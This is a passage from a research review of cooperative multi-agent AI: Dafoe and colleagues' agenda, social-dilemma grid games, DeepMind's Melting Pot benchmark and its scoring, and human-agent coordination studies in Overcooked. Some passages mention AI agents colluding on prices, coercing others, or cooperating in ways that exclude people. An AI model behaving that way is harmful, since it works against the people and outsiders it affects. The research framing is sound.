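1. AI systems will meet one another, and people, in mixed-motive settings, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues state this outright.
2. Cooperation is a general skill that researchers can study and improve. They state this too, mostly on the evidence of human history.
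3. Simulated games let researchers measure cooperation under controlled and repeatable conditions. They ask for measurable environments and leave the rest implied.
4. Agents trained from scratch show dynamics that will matter for the AI systems people deploy. This is only implied.

### Mixed motives

Their everyday example is a driver who needs to cross several busy lanes and depends on another driver to make room. The second driver may do so only if the first will move on and not stay in the lane. On a larger scale, they use pandemic preparedness, where all countries would gain from sharing data and pooling supplies, but each comes under pressure to break its promises in a crisis.

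Much of the best-known AI research had concentrated on contests such as chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues argue that such games are unusual. They note that there are 144 distinct games for two players with two actions each, if only the ranking of outcomes matters, and that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. They also sorted multi-agent papers by keyword and compared citations. Work on pure conflict received around 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, against 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research.

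The sorting was rough, as the authors say, and a count of possible games does not show how often each kind occurs in real life. But the premise holds as long as mixed motives are common, and the traffic example alone makes that hard to dispute.

### Cooperation as a general skill

Dafoe and colleagues argue that people could at first solve only a few cooperation problems, but developed an increasingly general ability that covers personal disputes, cross-border pollution and arms control. In the *Nature* comment, Larson and her colleagues give a further reason to work on this ability directly. They doubt that work on other kinds of AI will produce cooperative intelligence as a side effect, according to the University of Waterloo's announcement, *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021).

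*Open Problems* divides the skill of cooperating into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and uses small games to show what each contributes. In the game for understanding, two researchers choose between problems C and D. The first prefers C whatever the second chooses, while the second is happy with either as long as they work together. If the second doesn't know the first's preference, she may choose D, leaving both worse off, but once she knows it she chooses C.

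Players also need to communicate in Stag Hunt. In the version used here, two players who hunt the stag together get 1 each, a lone stag hunter loses 1.2, and a player who hunts hare always gets 0. A player should therefore hunt the stag only if she is more than about 55 per cent sure that her partner will too. Saying "stag" can make her that confident, because a partner who believes her does best by joining her.

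Talk is not enough in Chicken, because each driver wants the other to swerve and may pretend not to hear. A driver who can credibly commit to going straight gives the other a clear reason to swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can promise to cooperate if and only if the other does. If the promise is binding, the other player gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Institutions, which here include informal norms as well as laws, can make such promises binding or change the payoffs.

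This list is useful, but it leaves open whether an agent good at one of the four abilities is likely to be good at the rest. Some of them can work against cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, players who can follow each other's reasoning far enough will defect from the start. Dafoe and colleagues also mention experiments in which people contributed more to a public good when they had to decide quickly. Clean Up and Commons Harvest cover only some of the abilities. In their ordinary form, players have no language and no way to sign a contract, so they must rely on watching one another and on whatever norms they can enforce with their beams.

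### What the games had to offer

Dafoe and colleagues describe themselves as "especially impressed by and immersed in the achievements of deep learning". Learning systems need environments to learn from, so they ask for ones that give suitable feedback and in which cooperative capabilities are crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable and measurable. Their workshop announcement three months earlier had a shorter list that did not mention feedback or measurement.

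Clean Up meets most of these requirements. Apples provide feedback, nobody scores unless somebody cleans, and ordinary selfish learners fail while some modified learners succeed. Its weak point is measurement, because a group's total reward is easy to record but can be high even when nobody cooperates. In the original Commons Harvest, for example, total reward recovered because agents kept removing one another from the game.

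The case for control and repetition rests more on what researchers had been doing since 2017, which was changing one feature of a game at a time. Nobody can rerun a fishery or a city's traffic this way. Yoram Bachrach, who co-wrote both founding texts, later made the point explicitly in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), which describes the closed world of a board game as a sandbox for investigating interaction and communication. *Open Problems* mentions grid worlds only briefly, as the state of the art in research on how norms emerge among reinforcement learners.

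### From training runs to deployed systems

Measuring how agents behave in a game has little practical use unless deployed systems resemble those agents in some relevant way. Dafoe and colleagues do not argue that they will, but two of their points offer some support for the idea. The first is that learning algorithms often find solutions their designers neither expected nor wanted, so groups of machines may arrive at arrangements, good or bad, that human groups do not. The second is that much cooperation depends on conventions and precedents, and they wanted to start work before widespread AI systems locked society into poor ones.

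Jesse Clifton (2020) makes another argument in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which is concerned with catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Clifton warns that game theory's rational player may be a poor model of a trained system, which may rely on a complex network of rules of thumb. If so, researchers have to train agents and observe how they behave.

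These are good reasons to experiment with learning agents of some kind, but weaker reasons to expect a network that has learned only to collect apples to behave like a commercial assistant. The assumption was understandable in 2020, because reinforcement learning had recently made rapid progress in go and StarCraft, and Dafoe and colleagues cite that progress as a reason to begin. But Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, called the *Nature* comment's support for MARL plausible but not obvious when he summarised it in his *Alignment Newsletter*. He suggested that it might be better to pretrain a large language model and then fine-tune it to be cooperative using human judgements.

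### The alternatives

The agenda was broader than reinforcement learning. According to Shah, the *Nature* comment covers cooperation among AI systems, between AI systems and people, and among people using AI as a tool, and it promotes MARL for the first of these. *Open Problems* devotes most of its length to the four capabilities, drawing on economics, political science, cryptography and law.

Theory is a large part of it. Much of the discussion of institutions concerns social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that give people a reason to be honest. Clifton gives theory still more weight. Only one of his six research areas is about contemporary machine learning, and the others cover governance, credible commitments, bargaining, systems with people in the loop and the foundations of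 rationality.

He takes an example from the political scientist Robert Powell that shows how much theory can establish without training anything. Two countries dispute a territory worth $d$ to each of them. The first would win a war with probability $p$, and war would cost each side $c$. The expected value of fighting is therefore $pd - c$ for the first country and $(1-p)d - c$ for the second. If both trust a simulator of the war, they can run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. Their expected values are then $pd$ and $(1-p)d$, so each side saves $c$. For this to work, the countries must agree on $p$ and the loser must accept the result. Clifton therefore treats private information and the difficulty of making credible promises as the more plausible causes of war between rational parties.

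Negotiation agents were another option. Researchers had studied automated bargaining for decades, usually with programs that exchanged offers under a fixed protocol, and newer systems learned from records of past negotiations. Sarit Kraus had argued in 1997 that the field should study mixed motives as well as pure common interest. Dafoe and colleagues discuss this work at several points and also cite the board game Diplomacy, in which players form alliances, as a growing area of mixed-motive research.

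Language models received much less attention. Dafoe and colleagues call shared background knowledge between people and machines perhaps the greatest challenge of its kind. They note that the best text generators came from large-scale training on unlabelled data, and discuss these systems as a route to useful chatbots. For communication among machines, they look mainly to fixed protocols and to agents that invent their own signals, though they concede that these invented languages usually lack basic features of human ones, such as building complex meanings from simpler parts.

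Experiments with people were possible too. MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker* describes one in which people played three games with either a person or a machine as their partner. They were about as likely to cooperate with the machine as with a person. Pairs of machines scored highest, because they cooperated more reliably and never lied. The algorithm worked out some promising strategies in advance, then learned which to use from its partner's actions. Dafoe and colleagues say in *Open Problems* that machines meant for human partners are more likely to succeed if their design accounts for human habits and expectations, but they do not make tests with people a condition of progress in simulated games.

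### Reservations at the time

Some of the objections came from the field's founders. Dafoe and colleagues warn that agents who cooperate well can harm everyone outside their group, as criminals do when they use reputation systems on hidden marketplaces, or as firms might if their pricing algorithms learned to collude. The same abilities can help agents coerce others. An agent can use its understanding of another's goals to find weak points, and its ability to make credible promises to make credible threats. Commons Harvest had already provided a small example, when agents sustained a patch of apples by keeping the others out.

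They nevertheless hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to benefit society. One argument is that cooperation by definition helps those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. They also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out when everyone has them, much as training every chess player leaves their relative strength unchanged. Their third argument is the long-run success of larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to states. They leave open when the harms would outweigh the benefits. The argument that coercive gains cancel out also depends on those gains being shared, so it would offer little reassurance if one company or government had much better negotiating agents than anyone else.

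In late 2020, Andrew Critch gave a harsher assessment in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which rated research areas by how much they would help prevent AI from causing a catastrophe comparable to human extinction. He gave MARL 2 out of 10, against 7 for computational social choice, and described his scores as entirely subjective. He expected companies to use MARL mainly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. He thought the most promising part was work on cooperation between separately trained agents, which might prevent destructive conflicts but could also make it easier for machines to cooperate in ways that exclude people. He rated MARL's educational value higher, at 6 out of 10, because it lets researchers see for themselves how difficult it is to get a group of agents to behave well. The experiments can therefore be worth running even if nobody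 deploys the agents.

Another worry was that toy worlds differ from deployed systems. Critch classed MARL as research on several AI systems with no people present. Dafoe and colleagues gave the example of self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only edged forward at a junction. An agent trained only with other agents may have the same trouble, however well it scores.

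### What would count as success

*Open Problems* sets no pass mark for game environments, but its aims and the doubts about them suggest four tests:

- Findings should be reliable. If guilt makes agents clean the river, it should do so again when another team repeats the experiment with new training runs or a slightly different version of the game.
- Researchers should be able to measure progress. That takes a score which separates cooperation from skill at collecting apples or driving rivals away.
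- Methods should transfer to other games and unfamiliar partners, and eventually to AI systems that learn in a different way.
- The work should matter to people, either because agents can cooperate with them or because the results help to explain or improve how people cooperate with one another.

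## 2021 to 2022: Melting Pot and testing with unfamiliar co-players

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained a group of agents together and then reported the reward that same group earned. Researchers in other areas of machine learning give such training scores little weight. They judge an image classifier, for example, by its results on pictures that were not in its training data. Agents that have overfitted to one another can score well even if they can't cooperate with agents they haven't trained with.

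DeepMind released Melting Pot in 2021 to provide the missing test of how agents perform with unfamiliar co-players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) explains that a new test for a single agent usually requires a new game, which takes much longer to make than a new set of labelled images. Creating a new multi-agent test can take less work because each agent is part of the others' environment, so an agent that meets new co-players on a familiar map faces a new problem. The team therefore used held-out co-player evaluation, in which they trained a set of co-players only for use in tests and kept them out of the training of the agents being evaluated.

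### Forerunners

The political scientist Robert Axelrod had run tournaments between unfamiliar players around 1980. People sent him computer programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat won the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63.

Tit-for-tat's success depended partly on the other entries. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the first tournament's scores by dividing the programs into three groups of five in every possible way and having the group winners meet in a final. Tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of these contests, while another program won 30 per cent. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reran the second tournament 25,000 times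 with the surviving code. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, but the paper also found that the original field had been especially favourable to it.

Shortly before Melting Pot, the deep-learning researchers Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied a related problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, in which agents must work with a partner they have never met, without practising first. In their simplest game, two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Choosing the same lever earns them 1 point, except for one lever that earns only 0.9. Pairs trained in self-play settled on a 1-point lever and scored perfectly. But separate training runs settled on different levers, so agents from different runs scored nothing when paired. Strangers do best by choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can tell apart from the rest.

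Both players in the lever game want the same thing. Melting Pot extended testing with unfamiliar co-players to games in which the players' interests conflict.

### From substrate to scenario

In Melting Pot, a substrate plus a background population makes a scenario. The substrate is the physical game world without its players, such as the river and orchard of Clean Up. The background population consists of ready-made co-players, which the team calls bots. The agents under test are the focal population. A test has four steps:

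1. A researcher trains a focal population on the substrate. Any training method will do, with as much practice as the researcher likes, but the agents never train on the scenario.
2. An evaluation program draws focal agents independently at random for some of the player slots and puts bots in the others.
3. Everyone plays. The focal agents see only their usual view of the game, and their networks no longer change.
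4. The program averages the rewards of the focal players over a number of episodes.

Because agents are drawn independently in step 2, a population can't rely on a fixed division of labour. If two of its seven agents always clean the river and five always eat, it may do well in training, but the draw can produce seven eaters. Agents do better if they can take on whichever job the others are neglecting.

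Leibo and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car company to explain why they mix focal agents with bots. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so they have to drive well in both cases. With $m$ focal players and $n$ bots, a scenario is in resident mode when $m > n$ and in visitor mode when $m < n$. Some scenarios have equal numbers of each. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) misprints the visitor condition as $n < m$, which is the resident condition.

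In one visitor scenario for Clean Up, three focal players join four bots that do little except clean. The focal players should eat the apples, since more cleaning would be wasted effort. In one resident scenario, four focal players share the map with three bots that never clean, so the focal players have to keep the river clean themselves. Other scenarios contain bots that switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps, or bots that clean only while enough others do.

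The 2021 version also has a universalization mode without bots. It draws one focal agent and fills every slot with copies of it, to test what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. In Clean Up, an agent that only eats (a pure free-rider) or only cleans (a pure altruist) fails this test, because the group needs to do both.

### How to build a co-player

The team specified, trained and then quality-checked its bots. A designer first decided what a bot should do and wrote a reward for it. The game software records events, such as a player zapping another or eating an apple, so the designer could reward a bot directly for cleaning. The bot therefore had a much easier task than a focal agent, which has to work out from images and apples alone that cleaning is useful.

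For behaviour too complicated to train with a single reward, Melting Pot used a method called the puppet. A puppet's network receives a goal as an extra input. During training, the goal changes at random intervals, and the network earns reward for pursuing the current one. After training, a short hand-written program sets the goals using rules of the form "if this event happens, switch to that behaviour". One example is the Clean Up bot that cleans only when others clean.

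Bots must also cope with unfamiliar focal agents, so the team trained them alongside other agents, some of which were likely to behave like focal agents. It then ran each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes with a fixed set of other bots and rejected any that had not learned the intended behaviour.

The Commons Harvest map whose rooms have two entrances posed a harder problem, because the two players guarding a room must trust each other not to strip it of apples. Earlier work had shown that existing agents rarely learned to do this, so the team penalised bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. The bots learned to treat the line as a wall, so each guarded its own entrance and ate only the apples on its own side. A focal agent can rely on such a bot, even though the bot has learned nothing about trust. Designers can therefore test for an ability that no trained agent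 yet has.

### The score

The main measure is the focal per-capita return, the average reward of the focal players:

$$\bar R(f \mid \mathcal M, c, g) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb E[R_i]$$

Here $f$ is the focal population, $\mathcal M$ the substrate and $g$ the background population. There are $N$ players, of whom $m$ are focal. The marker $c_i$ is 1 if player $i$ is focal and 0 if it is a bot, so the bots' rewards do not count. $\mathbb E[R_i]$ is player $i$'s total reward in an episode, averaged over the random draw of players and the chance events of the game.

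Returns are much larger in some games than in others, so the team rescales them by the lowest and highest returns that any tested agent achieved in the same scenario:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar R - \bar R_{\min}}{\bar R_{\max} - \bar R_{\min}}$$

This is min-max normalization, in which the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario, which ordinary focal agents may not do. The exploiter's return roughly estimates the highest possible return.

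Suppose two populations are trained on an invented eight-player game. Population A learns to share food with everyone. Population B learns to share only with players who share back, and its members lose a lot of time to feuds during training. In the visitor scenario, two focal agents, taken from the population being tested, join six bots that rob anyone who never retaliates.

| | Random agent | Best agent | Population A | Population B |
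|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return in self-play | 5 | 45 | 40 | 15 |
| Score in self-play | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Return as visitors | 4 | 44 | 8 | 36 |
| Score as visitors | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The two visitors from population A earn 6 and 10, an average of 8, which gives a score of (8 − 4)/(44 − 4) = 0.10. The six bots may earn 30 each in the same episodes, but their earnings don't count toward the score. Someone who looked only at self-play would choose A, although B does far better with unfamiliar co-players.

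### The first results

The 2021 release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, an established actor-critic method; V-MPO, a newer method with some of the best results on single-agent tests; and OPRE, which was designed for games with several players. Each algorithm came in a selfish version and, except in zero-sum games, a prosocial version that learned from the group's average reward. For each game, the team trained as many agents as the game has players, each for a billion steps, or a million episodes of 1,000 steps. This required a distributed computing system. The team trained each algorithm only once per game, so the results do not show how much performance would vary between runs.

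V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and A3C, but the three were about equal in games with mixed motives. In those games, scores differed more between selfish and prosocial training than between algorithms.

Several of these games, labelled "in the Matrix", turn a payoff table into a grid world. Eight players gather tokens that stand for choices, such as cooperating and defecting. When one player fires a beam at another, the two play the underlying game once, with each player's choice weighted by the tokens it carries. In the prisoner's dilemma version, two cooperators get 3 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If a player with three cooperation tokens and one defection token meets a pure cooperator, the first player gets 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.25 and the cooperator gets 2.25. The player with the lower payoff then leaves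 the game for 200 steps. If the payoffs are equal, the player who was hit leaves.

The next table gives average returns per focal player for the two versions of OPRE. The reciprocators in its second row cooperate until other players have defected on them twice, and then defect against everyone.

| Game and company | Selfish | Prosocial | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, self-play | 7.1 | 22.8 | – | 0.9 |
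| Prisoner's dilemma, one visitor among seven reciprocators | 46.8 | 7.5 | 60.8 | 5.0 |
| Stag Hunt, self-play | 29.5 | 41.6 | – | 1.2 |
| Stag Hunt, one visitor among seven hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 | 54.4 | 1.3 |
| Stag Hunt, one visitor among seven stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 | 65.9 | 2.7 |
| Commons Harvest (open), self-play | 16.2 | 64.0 | – | 30.0 |
| Commons Harvest (open), with two greedy bots among 16 players | 16.1 | 23.7 | 16.1 | 10.1 |
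| Commons Harvest (open), with six greedy bots among 16 players | 16.7 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 2.3 |

Prosocial agents earned more in self-play in all three games, but in the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt they did much worse with unfamiliar co-players. Leibo and colleagues call this overfitting. They argue that prosocial agents had trained only with other cooperators and learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

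That explains the result among hare hunters, where an agent that keeps hunting stag gets nothing. It does not explain why prosocial agents also did worse among seven stag hunters, or among reciprocators that start out cooperating. The removal rule is probably another cause. When two stag hunters meet, they earn the same reward, but only the one that fired first stays in the game. This gives a selfish agent a strong reason to fire first, but not a prosocial agent, which earns the group average whichever of the two leaves. If this is right, some of the gap comes from the removal rule and not from naive cooperation.

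Prosocial training also failed even with familiar partners in one chemistry game, where players carry molecules to keep food-producing reactions going. In self-play, the selfish OPRE agents earned 238 each and the prosocial ones earned 5. Leibo and colleagues attribute such failures to the lazy agent problem.

Clean Up was the main exception. All three selfish populations earned zero in self-play, while the prosocial ones earned between 37 and 189 per player. Only prosocial agents learned to play it significantly better than random agents. On the open map of Commons Harvest, selfish agents earned about half as much as agents moving at random, because they were skilled enough to strip the orchard. Prosocial agents earned more than either, and kept some of their advantage when two greedy bots joined. With six greedy bots, they earned less than the selfish agents, because the bots ate what the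 prosocial agents had left to regrow.

Leibo and colleagues conclude that to succeed on Melting Pot, agents will need to be able to switch between selfish and prosocial behaviour depending on their co-players. Neither type of training rewarded them for learning when to switch.

The exploiters had trouble with dilemmas too. In Clean Up, four exploiters trained alongside the three free-riding bots earned nothing, while prosocial V-MPO agents earned 28 each. Although the exploiters had trained on the test itself, each pursued its own reward, so they faced the same social dilemma as any other selfish group. The team suggests that exploiters who share rewards among themselves would give a better upper limit.

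The universalization tests exposed populations that depended on specialists. The OPRE agents that earned 238 each in the chemistry game earned only 1.5 when copies of one agent filled every slot. In the two Collaborative Cooking games, where players prepare dishes together, every population scored zero even in self-play, no better than random.

### Melting Pot 2.0

The second release, in 2022, more than doubled the number of substrates, to over 50. Agapiou and colleagues report more than 250 scenarios, and the current repository, Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, lists more than 256. The repository no longer includes the universalization test among its measures.

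The main change to the protocol was support for roles. Players in the first version generally had to have the same kinds of observations and actions, but in the second these can depend on a player's role, and researchers train agents for each role. In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, sixteen players plant and eat berries; eight prefer red and eight prefer green. The more berries of one colour there are on the map, the faster that colour ripens, so everyone gains if the group plants mostly one colour, but the two sides disagree about which. One scenario places four agents that prefer red among twelve bots that plant green, and because the agents are outnumbered, they do best to go along with green.

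Another new game, Boat Race, has six players who must find partners and row across a river. The boat moves quickly if both partners paddle. A player who paddles while their partner makes an ineffective stroke loses half a point. In one scenario, only one of the five available partners paddles, and the focal player has eight races to find that partner.

Agapiou and colleagues also revised the baselines and ran each algorithm three times per game. A3C, renamed ACB, moved from last place to first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. They attribute this mainly to PopArt, a component that rescales rewards so that the same learning settings work in games with very different scores. In 2021, V-MPO used PopArt but A3C did not. In 2022, all three algorithms used it. The 2021 ranking may therefore have reflected this engineering detail more than any difference in social ability.

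Prosocial agents again scored lower than selfish ones overall, and again only they beat random play in Clean Up. But this time they also did best in the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt games, where they had mostly done worse than selfish agents in 2021. The team had changed the games, the bots and the learning algorithms between the releases, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. The results in Clean Up and on the open map of Commons Harvest were consistent across both releases, so they are firmer evidence. These results agree with the earlier finding that ordinary selfish learners fail in these games.

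Every algorithm still scored poorly on Collaborative Cooking. Agapiou and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an extra training reward that most other researchers use in this game, without which agents rarely stumble on a complete recipe. In one type of scenario, an agent moving at random outscored all the trained ones. The bots there could cook well by themselves, and the random agent got in their way less than the trained agents did.

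The rescaled scores can also mislead. In the two-player game Coins, a random agent gets a large negative return, while two habitual defectors get close to zero. If the random agent got −90 and the best agent 10, defectors with a return of 0 would score 0.9. The team watched its agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate, despite their high scores. The top of the scale is also unreliable in scenarios where the exploiter did no better than the random agent, because mediocre agents then look close to the best possible.

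### What the score leaves out

An agent can score highly without cooperating. The score rewards the focal population's success, which requires cooperation in some scenarios and taking advantage of others in some. In one prisoner's dilemma scenario, a single focal agent joins seven bots that nearly always cooperate, and its objective, according to the 2021 description, is to exploit them. The selfish A3C agents earned 31 each there, and the prosocial ones earned 6. Contestants in 2023 raised their scores partly by working against the bots.

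An average also does not show how the focal players divide their rewards. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge this for the Commons Harvest map with defensible rooms. Taking turns in the rooms could be much fairer than letting a few players keep the others out, but it would not raise the score if the total harvest were the same.

Leibo and colleagues anticipated the objection about harm and proposed secondary measures. One is the average return of the bots, which falls if the focal agents do well at their expense. Another measures how equally the bots share their positive returns:

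$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left|r_i^+ - r_j^+\right|}{2n\sum_{i} r_i^+}$$

Here $n$ is the number of bots and $r_i^+$ is bot $i$'s return, with any negative return set to zero. If all the bots earn the same, $Q$ is 1. If two bots earn 30 and 10, $Q = 1 - 40/160 = 0.75$.

By these measures, the prosocial agents looked better. Bots earned more on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, except in the chemistry and cooking games, which the prosocial agents had not learned to play well. The prosocial agents also usually did not make the bots' rewards less equal. In Chicken, bots earned much more with prosocial agents, but their rewards were slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found a prosocial partner to exploit.

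The two releases nevertheless rank algorithms by focal return. Agapiou and colleagues explain that they wanted one clear measure for every game, and that the total reward of all players is always zero in purely competitive games. This is a fair reason not to use total reward across the whole suite, but a weaker one for leaving the bots' welfare out of the main score in social dilemmas, where it can be measured from the same test episodes.

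Another limit is that agents do not learn during a test. Their networks include a memory, so they can respond to what the bots did earlier in an episode, as some scenarios require, but they cannot carry a lesson over to the next episode. Because the bots do not learn either, an agent trained to influence what others learn, as in opponent shaping, cannot use that skill in a test, though it may still benefit from the policy it developed in training. The games also have no language, which the 2021 team named as the largest area of multi-agent research it had left out. Researchers later adapted the protocol for language-model agents.

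The choice of bots affects every result. In Axelrod's first tournament, according to Rapoport and colleagues, two programs willing to defect first largely determined the order of the eight that were not. A few unusual bots could have a similar effect in Melting Pot, and Leibo and colleagues accept that any overall ranking depends on how much each scenario contributes. Using many scenarios makes it less likely that a few bots will determine the ranking, but the same team designed most of the bots and trained them with a small set of algorithms.

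The designers could misjudge what a scenario rewards. They expected a visitor among reciprocators in the prisoner's dilemma to do best by cooperating until near the end of the episode. In the 2021 tests, selfish agents earned between 33 and 52 points in that scenario, and prosocial agents about 8 to 10. Leibo and colleagues wanted agents that could deal with unfamiliar individuals "who may well be human", but all the co-players in their tests were trained networks, so an agent's scores are only indirect evidence of how it would get on with people.

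## 2019 to 2025: people playing with learned agents and in the same games

Researchers have compared learned agents with people in two ways. Some studies pair a person with an agent and measure how well the two do together. Others have people play among themselves in a game built for agents, then compare their behavior with that of the agents. An agent can do well on one test and poorly on the other. One that always makes way may be an excellent partner even though no person plays like that, and one that free-rides as often as people do would be a poor partner despite being a good model of them.

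### Overcooked and the trouble with self-play

Most partner studies use Overcooked, a simplified version of a commercial video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a test of coordination. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup, which earns both of them 20 points. Because their rewards are identical, neither player gains by free-riding, so the game is not a social dilemma. The difficulty is in dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

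By then, self-play had produced agents that beat experts at go and other competitive games without playing people in training. Carroll and colleagues argued that this success would not carry over to shared tasks. An opponent's mistake in a zero-sum game can only help an agent that has planned for the worst, but in a shared task the agent expects its partner to make the best move, and a mistake lowers the payoff for both. In one of their examples, the agent aims for a joint payoff of 8, but the person makes the wrong move and each gets 1.

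The team recorded pairs of people playing and trained a network to copy their moves, a technique called behavioural cloning. It then trained an agent with this imitation player as its partner. Sixty people recruited online each played in five kitchens with one kind of agent. These agents had been trained in self-play, in a small population of agents, or with the imitation player. Agents trained with the imitation player scored significantly higher overall. They scored highest in three kitchens and were about level with the best of the others in the other two.

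Self-play agents did worse with people, but the gap was smaller than it had been with simulated people. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people worked out the agents' habits and adjusted to them. In one kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

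### Fictitious Co-Play

Recording people is slow and expensive. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to get the same benefit from a more varied set of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random starting point. Save three copies of each: one untrained, one from the point at which it earned half its final reward, and one fully trained.
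2. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 copies, which no longer learn.

Partners from separate training runs follow different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise round the ring, and the saved copies differ in skill. Since the partners never change, the new agent can only improve by adapting to them.

Including the less skilled copies in training greatly improved the results. With a partner that imitated a person, the full method led to 10.6 deliveries per episode, against 4.7 when the team left out the untrained and half-trained copies. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Deliveries with the imitation partner also rose from 8.4 with four training partners to 10.6 with 32, then levelled off.

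The team then recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute episodes with a series of different agents. Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents per dish. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 67 dishes per person and between three and four per episode across all the agents. Pairs with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more dishes than pairs with agents trained in self-play, in a population or with a model that imitated people (p < 0.001 in each case). The Fictitious Co-Play agents also used both pots about equally, as people did, while the others strongly favoured one.

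After every two episodes, participants chose which of their last two partners they preferred. They favoured Fictitious Co-Play over every alternative, but the evidence was much weaker than for the scores. The preference over the agent trained with an imitation person only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), so Strouse and colleagues overstate the result when they call the preference over all the alternatives strong.

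Fictitious Co-Play also assumes that people want what the game rewards. The 2023 paper *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives a counterexample in a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice but a person may prefer to cook with tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils the person's tomato soup because all its training partners had learned to pursue the score, and it had never practiced with one that preferred anything else.

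### Partners people like

People's preferences among agents do not depend on score alone. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, participants preferred agents trained with a model that imitated human play to those trained in a population, although their delivery counts did not differ significantly. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), by Kevin McKee and two co-authors, examined such preferences in Coins, where players can gain at each other's expense. Participants played with several trained agents and rated how warm and competent each seemed. These ratings predicted which agents participants said they preferred, even after accounting for score. They also predicted whether a participant would choose to play another round with the same agent or alone.

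Testbeds like Melting Pot rank agents by the reward they collect, but a high-scoring agent that seems cold may end up with no partners if people can choose whom they play with.

### New partners in new kitchens

By 2023, at least one agent could match a skilled person as a partner in a single kitchen. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. People scored higher on average with one agent, which was trained to cope with several conventions, than the 3.25 they averaged with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

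These agents had trained in the same kitchen where they later played with people. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many layouts, because it would need more general strategies. According to Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Jha and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 with a method called cross-environment cooperation. They trained a self-play agent in a great many computer-generated kitchens, and it coordinated better with people it had never played with before.

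Zhang and colleagues combined this idea with Fictitious Co-Play. They trained several self-play agents across generated kitchens, saved copies of each from early, middle and late in training, and trained a new agent with these copies as partners in varied kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does, so predicting it well requires learning something about the partner.

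In the user study, 73 people played short games with six kinds of agent in two of the standard kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. Four of the other agents had trained in those kitchens and the new agent had not, so this is good evidence that varied training helps agents work with strangers. However, the study covers only two layouts of one game in which both players want the same thing.

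### The missing test in Clean Up

Nobody in Overcooked has a reason to free-ride, so these results are weak evidence of how people behave in the grid-world social dilemmas. In June 2025, Hughes and colleagues wrote that multi-agent reinforcement learning in Clean Up "was never validated in an experiment with real human participants". They listed a dozen earlier studies that had used the game.

This is a considerable admission from a team that includes several of the game's original researchers. Some of those studies had drawn on guilt, reciprocity or concern for others as explanations of human cooperation, and the lack of a test with people weakens those explanations. It matters less for findings about learning algorithms, such as the failure of ordinary selfish learners, because these do not depend on how people behave.

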